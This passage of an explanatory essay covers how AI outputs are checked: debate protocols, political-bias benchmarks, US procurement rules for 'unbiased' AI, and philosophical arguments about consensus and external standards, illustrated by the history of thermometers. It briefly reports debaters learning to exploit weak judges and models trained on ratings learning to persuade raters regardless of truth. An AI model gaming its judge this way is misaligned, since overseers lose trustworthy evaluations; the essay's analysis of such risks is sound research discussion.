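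An honest prover can win under these conditions if it knows the answer to every smaller claim. If it knows only an unstable argument, it loses even when it is right. The paper treats this as better than accepting false arguments, since the judge can't tell an unstable but correct argument from a false one. For mathematics, where arguments often depend on every step, the paper suggests requiring proofs in Lean and saving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

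An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem's proof fail. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error. The paper reports no experiments, so the theory hasn't yet been shown to work with language models.

### What the judge still decides

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews several experiments with simpler forms of debate, which have had mixed results. In early studies, judges couldn't see the whole text of a long story, and short debates about it didn't make them more accurate. In a later study, debaters could consult a text that was hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than having one adviser argue for a single answer.

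Researchers have since used debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a fixed, weaker language model as the judge and found that debaters learned to exploit it less than models did under ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. In another experiment from the 2026 review, training with a weaker judge made models more accurate in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, so it can still favour persuasion over accuracy when the opponent fails to expose a misleading argument.

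The distinction between humans and weaker AI models in the review's title matters for all these experiments. Researchers often use a weak model in place of a human judge because it costs less. If people correct their judgements during a debate and weak models don't, such experiments may underrate debate with human judges. But developers who train on hundreds of thousands of debates can't have a person judge each one, so the results for weak models may be more relevant in practice.

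The guarantee for prover–estimator debate assumes that the human verdict at the last level is correct. Whether that verdict is an external standard depends on what the judge has to decide. If she looks up a library's version number, she will find the same one whatever she expected. But if she has to decide whether a passage implies that a character is lying, her verdict is an opinion, even if 20 rounds of debate led to that passage.

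Random mistakes by the judge slow training, but systematic mistakes can teach the debaters the wrong answer. If a debate depends on the capital of Pennsylvania and the judge is wrongly sure that it is Philadelphia, the debater who says Philadelphia wins. Theoretical work in the review finds that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A jury would not help if all its members made the same mistake.

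## Moral and political claims

An atlas can show that a debate judge is wrong to think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is much less clear what could show that someone is wrong about whether a government should raise the minimum wage, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could. But political statements usually also contain factual claims, which a grader can check separately.

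### Taking a sentence apart

Suppose a model writes about the United States: "The minimum wage should be raised because it reduces poverty."

The sentence presupposes a minimum wage, and a reader can look up the current rate in the statute. Measuring poverty requires a definition. The official US measure counts only cash income before tax, while a supplementary measure also counts benefits such as food assistance. Suppose the poverty line for a family is $32,000, and the family has $31,000 in wages and $2,000 in food benefits. A $2,000 raise lifts the family out of poverty if only cash counts, but if benefits count too, the family was already above the line.

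The claim that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty is causal, so economists test it by comparing similar places, only one of which raised its minimum. In a 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey, but other economists disputed their data. Economists have to forecast the effects of a raise that hasn't happened yet. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal minimum of $15 an hour would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs.

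Two people can accept both figures and still disagree about the policy, because one cares more about the families who escape poverty and the other about the workers who lose their jobs. The argument assumes, without saying so, that a reduction in poverty of this size is worth the job losses, and wage data cannot establish that. Evidence that the rise does not reduce poverty would still undermine the argument, though someone might support the rise anyway because she thinks low pay is unfair.

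### What would make "should" true?

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. They point out that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it, and that its opponents seem to have discovered something rather than changed their tastes. If realists are right, "should" claims have a ground truth. A grader then lacks only a way to check answers against it, and has to treat raters' agreement as fallible evidence.

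Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, and that they are all false because there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie defended this view in 1977, arguing that a requirement binding on everyone, whatever they want, would be unlike anything else in the universe. On this view, "Congress should raise the minimum wage" and "Congress should leave the minimum wage alone" are both false. A grader who marked only for truth would have to fail every such claim, including a defence of slavery and a condemnation of it. She would need some other standard, such as whether the advice helps people live together.

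Expressivists deny that moral sentences are descriptions. In their view, a woman who says Congress should raise the minimum wage is voicing support for an increase, as she might by cheering at a rally. The expressivist Simon Blackburn allows her to call her view "true", but thinks this only reaffirms it. A grader who marks the sentence correct is therefore taking her side, and shouldn't present the mark as a measurement. He can still check the factual beliefs behind her attitude and whether it fits her other attitudes.

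Relativists such as Gilbert Harman compare moral claims to claims about motion. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the track, and a policy can be right by one moral standard but wrong by another. A grader therefore has to name the standard first. If the standard is "a policy is right if it raises the incomes of the poorest tenth", economists can test the policy against data, and the result may contradict what human judges expected. But if the standard is whatever a society currently accepts, the right verdict changes when people change their minds, and a grader would find it with a good opinion poll.

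In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. A developer can't settle whether moral realism is true by going with the majority, especially if the realists are right, because realists think majorities can be wrong about morality.

### Three roles for annotators

Developers have to train their models on political questions, whichever view is correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's answers. As an *extension* of the designers, an annotator tries to answer as they would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. As a source of *evidence*, she tells them something they don't already know about the world or about what her community thinks. As an *authority*, she belongs to a representative group whose decisions the designers have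 agreed to accept, so the group's vote gives them a reason to act even if they think it is mistaken.

Each role needs a different procedure. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, which makes sense if the contractors are meant to extend the researchers' judgment. The same filter would make a panel unrepresentative by removing dissenters. Agreement between annotators is reassuring when they report a fact, but a panel that represents a divided public should disagree. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to have deferred to experts or the public while keeping most of the control, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

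Coyne doesn't discuss the minimum wage, but his criteria suggest these roles:

| Part of the sentence | What could check it | Role for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The current minimum wage | The statute | Evidence |
| What counts as poverty | A stated definition | Extension, or evidence of common usage |
| The effect on poverty | Comparisons of similar places | Evidence, from people who know the research |
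| Whether the gain is worth the cost | Disputed | Extension or authority |

The last row depends on metaethics, as Coyne acknowledges. He rules out treating annotators' judgments as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. A moral realist would reply that an independent standard exists, so thoughtful annotators could provide evidence about it.

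Coyne would also give annotators authority over some factual questions. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He thinks the public should have a say because refusals affect democratic debate. This is reasonable as long as the annotators decide only whether the model answers. Their vote can't change the fact that Joe Biden won, and if they voted for refusal, they would be withholding a true answer from people who asked for it.

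### Measuring balance

Developers often measure whether a model treats opposing political views alike, which doesn't require them to decide who is right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two responses by comparing their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

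Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as similar. It ran its own models with instructions to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect that difference. A model can score high by writing one-sided texts for both sides, as Sonnet 4.5 often did. Only 35% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view.

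Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with competing models', so Anthropic also tried other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could both miss the same problems. They also sometimes interpreted the instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

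OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics appears in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
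- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0.

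OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is weak evidence about bias in those that are. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean that a tenth of the political ones were biased.

### Why balance isn't accuracy

A model could write two equally long and persuasive essays about the minimum wage, one for each side, and support each with an invented study. It would do well on even-handedness even though both essays contained falsehoods. A model can also be biased without saying anything false, for example by reporting the 0.9 million people who would leave poverty and omitting the 1.4 million lost jobs. OpenAI likewise notes that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct".

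Even-handedness and accuracy can conflict. Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides, but on many causal questions one side has better evidence. An honest model asked to argue that vaccines cause autism, and then that they don't, should produce very different responses. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, and it asks for several perspectives only where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This rule is sensible, but it reintroduces human agreement, because someone has to judge where the consensus lies. A moral realist could add that there is no merit in balancing a right moral view against a wrong one.

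Asking users whether a model seems biased has a similar problem. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. This is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint, since Democrats saw it too, but it doesn't show that the answers were inaccurate. If the evidence on a topic favoured the left, accurate answers could look left-leaning to everyone. Automatic methods, such as those that sorted statements by political leaning in Canavan and colleagues' tests, may also confuse politics with accuracy.

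### Proposals for a truthfulness standard

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* (2021) that society should hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some institutions would evaluate systems before release, and others would judge their statements after release.

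The case for such rules is that one system can repeat a falsehood to millions of people, and existing law may not deter this. Laws against fraud and perjury usually depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a language model. Under a negligence standard, the adjudicator only has to decide whether the statement was false and whether a competent system would have detected the error.

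The US government has instead set rules for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideologically neutral" models don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion among the agendas to be excluded, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

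Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must collect documents from the vendor, such as the model's acceptable use policy and a summary of its training and evaluations. They must also give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts like Anthropic's. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. But the memo contains no procedure for deciding whether a disputed output is false or ideological.

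Later guidance tightened the requirements and then loosened them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published two drafts of a contract clause in 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the March draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft required vendors to "ensure" compliance. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final version is milder. It drops most references to the principles and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

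That clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026, though formal rulemaking continues. The same month, the Pentagon told its buyers to write both principles into their contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless extended.

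### Who decides what counts as ideological?

The main objection to all these rules is that whoever applies them gains some control over what counts as true. Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. Critics of the GSA clause have the same worry. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she supported testing models for bias, but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final clause was much better than the drafts, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

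Defenders can reply that the government is acting only as a customer. Vought's memo doesn't regulate what anyone else buys, and a vendor can often satisfy an agency by giving the model special instructions for that contract. This limits the danger, but the government is a very large customer, and a company may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone.

Another reply is that, without public rules, a few companies decide how their models talk about politics, and voters can't remove the people in charge. This is a fair objection to leaving everything to the companies. But users who dislike one company's choices can switch to another's model, whereas a government standard could apply to all the companies at once.

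The most convincing reply limits the adjudicator to claims that have an external standard, and requires published reasons and a right of appeal. Courts already decide whether statements are false in libel cases, and a losing party can challenge the evidence. If an official wrongly accused a model of misreporting the minimum wage, the vendor could produce the statute. The vendor would have no such defence if the official objected to a summary for putting the poverty figure before the job losses, or for giving one more space than the other, because the complaint would rest on the official's view of which mattered more.

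## The argument that every check rests on human agreement

A vendor can point to the minimum-wage statute only because everyone involved accepts it as the place to look. People also decide which tests to run on a program and which thermometers to trust. This suggests an argument that no standard is really external:

1. Every check needs a specification, instruments and a reading of the result.
2. People choose and accept all of these.
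3. Whatever rests on people's acceptance is social.
4. So no check lies outside consensus.

Suppose a hospital defines a fever as a temperature of at least 38°C, and a nurse reads 39.2 on a patient's thermometer. A sceptic asks why anyone should trust the thermometer. The hospital replies that the factory checked it against a better one, and the sceptic asks about that one. Each new check needs its own specification, instrument and reading, which the sceptic can also question. The chain has to stop somewhere, and it seems to stop at something people accept without a further check. If so, the nurse's reading and a rater's preference for one chatbot reply over another differ only in how many people accept them.

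### The problem of the criterion

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) restates the sceptic's ancient question using a version by the French essayist Montaigne. We need a good procedure to tell true appearances from false ones. To know that the procedure is good, we have to know that it sorts appearances correctly, which requires already knowing which appearances are true.

Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. Sceptics say we must answer each before the other, so we can't answer either. "Methodists" start with a criterion and use it to sort beliefs. John Locke, for example, trusted beliefs that came from sense experience. Chisholm objects that starting with a criterion is arbitrary, and that David Hume's strict version of Locke's criterion left Hume unable to know whether there are trees or houses. "Particularists"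 start with cases. The philosopher G. E. Moore would hold up his hand and say that he knew it was a hand, and that any theory implying otherwise was wrong. Chisholm sides with Moore and works out his criteria from such cases. He admits that this begs the question, but thinks every answer does, including the sceptic's.

This is a good reason to doubt that any check can prove its own reliability without assuming anything, but it doesn't justify replacing the check with consensus, because consensus is also a criterion. Someone who sorts beliefs by how many people share them has to know that popular beliefs tend to be true, which is circular in the same way. Chisholm himself refuses to make "the scientists of our culture circle" the final test of what we know.

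Finding out what people agree on also takes a check, such as a poll. If the result of every check were only a matter of agreement, the poll's result would be too, and finding out whether people agreed about that result would take a second poll.

### Truth as agreement

A defender of the argument could reply that truth itself is a kind of agreement. Two philosophers seem to have held this view.

Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. In his example, different people work out the speed of light from the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and experiments on the ground. Their results differ at first but converge as they improve their methods. Peirce says that investigation carries them to one conclusion "by a force outside of themselves". He adds that people could all accept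 an arbitrary proposition for as long as humanity lasts without making it the opinion that investigation would reach. In a manuscript, he wrote that the final conclusion "depends entirely upon the observations".

So even complete agreement among today's judges isn't what Peirce meant by truth. His definition has trouble with facts of history that seem to be lost for good. Peirce replied that nobody can say what a million more years of science would fail to find, which is a hope rather than an argument. He later described truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry, as Atkins (2018) notes in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*.

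The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas came closer to the argument's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he once held that the condition for a statement's truth is "the potential assent of all others". But he meant the assent people would give in an ideal discussion, where everyone with something to contribute is included, has an equal voice, speaks honestly and is under no pressure. Forty contractors following a company's instructions to rank chatbot replies fall far short of those conditions.

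Habermas soon saw problems with this theory and kept his main essay on it from appearing in English. A statement can be justified to everyone's satisfaction and still be false. He came to hold that the objective world makes factual statements true, and kept ideal consensus only as the definition of moral rightness. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, reads this later view as still a consensus theory, but one about agreements people actually reach. But Ueda also requires the agreement to capture the objective world reliably, and a group can't meet that condition just by agreeing that it has.

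### Choosing the thermometer but not the reading

The first premise is true of ordinary checks. Even with a proof in Lean, someone has to state the theorem, run the kernel and read the result. The second is nearly true, but the word "choose" wrongly suggests that people could have picked anything. A hospital that wants its thermometers to agree with one another can't pick just any kind, because some kinds give inconsistent readings.

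The third premise is the weak one, because "rests on acceptance" has two meanings. It can mean that people use a check only because they accept it, or that the check's result depends on what they accept. The definition of a fever rests on acceptance in both ways, but the thermometer reading does so only in the first. If the hospital raised the threshold to 39.5°C, the patient would no longer count as having a fever, but the thermometer would still read 39.2°C. It would also read 39.2°C if every nurse on the ward were sure he was well.

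The conclusion is therefore true only in the weak sense that every check in use is one somebody accepts. It doesn't follow that a check's verdict would change if people changed their minds about the answer, and an external standard rules out such a change.

### Blaming the instrument

The nurses could still refuse to believe the reading. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient is well, A₁ that the thermometer works, and A₂ that the nurse read it correctly. Then

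if H, A₁ and A₂ are all true, the reading is about 37;

the reading is 39.2;

so at least one of H, A₁ and A₂ is false.

Logic doesn't determine which. A nurse determined to keep H can always blame the thermometer, and sometimes she will be right. If people can explain away any unwelcome reading, it may seem that they choose the verdict.

But the nurse can test the excuse that the thermometer is faulty. If it reads two degrees too high, it should read about 2°C in melting ice. If it reads 0°C there, the fault would have to appear only near body temperature. She can also try two thermometers of other designs. Suppose each of the three has a 1 in 20 chance of a fault that would make it read 39°C for a healthy patient. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three are faulty is 1 in 8,000. If any fault would come from a sensor that all three share, the chance is still about 1 in 20,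 so the other thermometers help only if they can go wrong in different ways.

The nurse can always reject another reading without contradicting herself, but each excuse makes the next one harder to believe. Even if she rejects every reading, the patient's temperature stays the same. Investigators can also design tests that depend on fewer assumptions, which leaves fewer to blame for an unwelcome result.

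### How thermometers improved without a true one

People had to improve thermometers this way because at first nobody had a correct one to compare them with. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). According to NYU lecture notes on the book, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard.

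An obvious remedy was to mark every thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water. But Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that in the 1770s even the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. After Jean-André De Luc of Geneva spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Steam at standard pressure proved a steadier reference than boiling water.

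That fixed both ends of the scale but not the middle. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, one filled with alcohol reads 44°C and one filled with water reads 26°C. To find out which is right, we would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the real temperature, which we can't learn without a thermometer we already trust. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang said this circularity left him "completely stuck" when he began the book.

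De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he thought must give the midpoint between the two temperatures. On his scale, where water boils at 80, the mixture should read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. The chemist John Dalton disputed this, so someone who preferred alcohol could still attribute its low reading to a faulty assumption.

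In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault used a test that needed almost no theory of heat. He asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. NYU's notes give his results for mercury in two kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.4 | 149.8 |
| 250°C | 253.0 | 250.1 |
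| 350°C | 360.5 | 354.0 |

At the top of the range, the two mercury thermometers were 6.5 degrees apart, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Regnault also compared two air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of the air inside. Although he had filled them with air of different densities, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340°C.

The test rests on one assumption, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this. A defender of the consensus argument may say that the test therefore still depends on human agreement. But agreeing on the assumption doesn't determine which thermometers will pass, and mercury failed even though De Luc favoured it.

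Regnault's test showed that air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones, but not that they were correct. A set of broken thermometers stuck at 20°C would agree perfectly, so agreement counts only among instruments that also respond to heat. Even then, two types may each be consistent and still disagree with each other. When Regnault compared thermometers filled with air and with another gas, the readings were 3 degrees apart near 320°C.

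Further support came from William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, who later defined a temperature scale by a theory of heat engines instead of by any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers practically agreed with that scale.

Chang calls this improvement in rounds "epistemic iteration". People start with an unproven standard, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard using what they learned. The first standard for temperature was the feeling of warmth. People trusted early instruments without numbers because the liquid rose when they felt warmer. But if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bucket, the water will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives one reading, so investigators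 came to trust it over the sense of touch they had first used to check it. Regnault likewise used mercury thermometers for a small correction inside his air thermometer, at temperatures where mercury's faults hardly mattered.

The rounds don't always succeed. Chang's example is alchemy, whose attempts to make gold failed. When the rounds do succeed, the evidence is agreement between instruments, such as mercury and air thermometers. This differs from agreement between people, who can persuade one another to change their opinions.

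### What carries over to AI

Developers can also test a checker for self-consistency before they know the right answers. If an LLM judge prefers whichever of two essays comes first, it is unfit to compare them, even though nobody knows which essay is better. A judge that accepts everything is like a stuck thermometer. Developers can catch it by giving it outputs in which they planted errors, just as they can check a thermometer in melting ice, because they know the right answer in advance.

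Answer keys have also improved in rounds. Experts wrote keys to measure models, and models then helped correct those keys. As with the hands in the bucket, people came to rely less on the original standard and more on an instrument it had helped establish.

The comparison fails in three ways. First, a model trained against a checker may learn to exploit it, whereas air doesn't change its behaviour to get a better reading. Second, Regnault assumed that there is only one correct value, which may be false for some of the qualities that people rate. If two readers disagree about whether a condolence letter is warm enough, neither is necessarily wrong. Third, LLM judges often learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share the same errors, like three thermometers with the same bad sensor.

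### Marks of independence

These cases suggest four practical signs that a check is independent of the people who use it:

- its verdict can surprise its makers, as Regnault's results would have surprised De Luc;
- different methods with different sources of error give the same answer, as when an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device all put mercury's freezing point near −40°C;
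- the system under evaluation can't influence the checker;
- outsiders can rerun the check.

The main kinds of external check have these marks to different degrees:

| | Can surprise its makers | Different methods | Out of the system's reach | Outsiders can rerun it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes, by rejecting a trusted argument | Separately written kernels | If the model can't alter the statement or axioms | If the code is public |
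| Tests | Yes, by failing trusted code | New tests by someone else, or a proof | If the model can't see or edit the tests | With the same code and tests |
| Documents | Yes, by contradicting a belief | Records that don't copy one another | If the model can't plant or edit sources | If the same version is available |
| Events | Yes, by going against the forecasts | Separate measurements | If the model can't affect the outcome | Experiments can be repeated; for other events, only the records can be checked again |

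The four marks apply only to the check that someone has specified. A Lean proof can have all four marks and still prove a different statement from the one in the paper, as with the lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

A panel of paid raters also has some features of an external check. Its verdict can surprise the company that hired it, and another company can repeat the check with a new panel. But the second panel may share the first one's mistakes, and a model trained on ratings can learn to persuade both panels whether or not its answers are correct.
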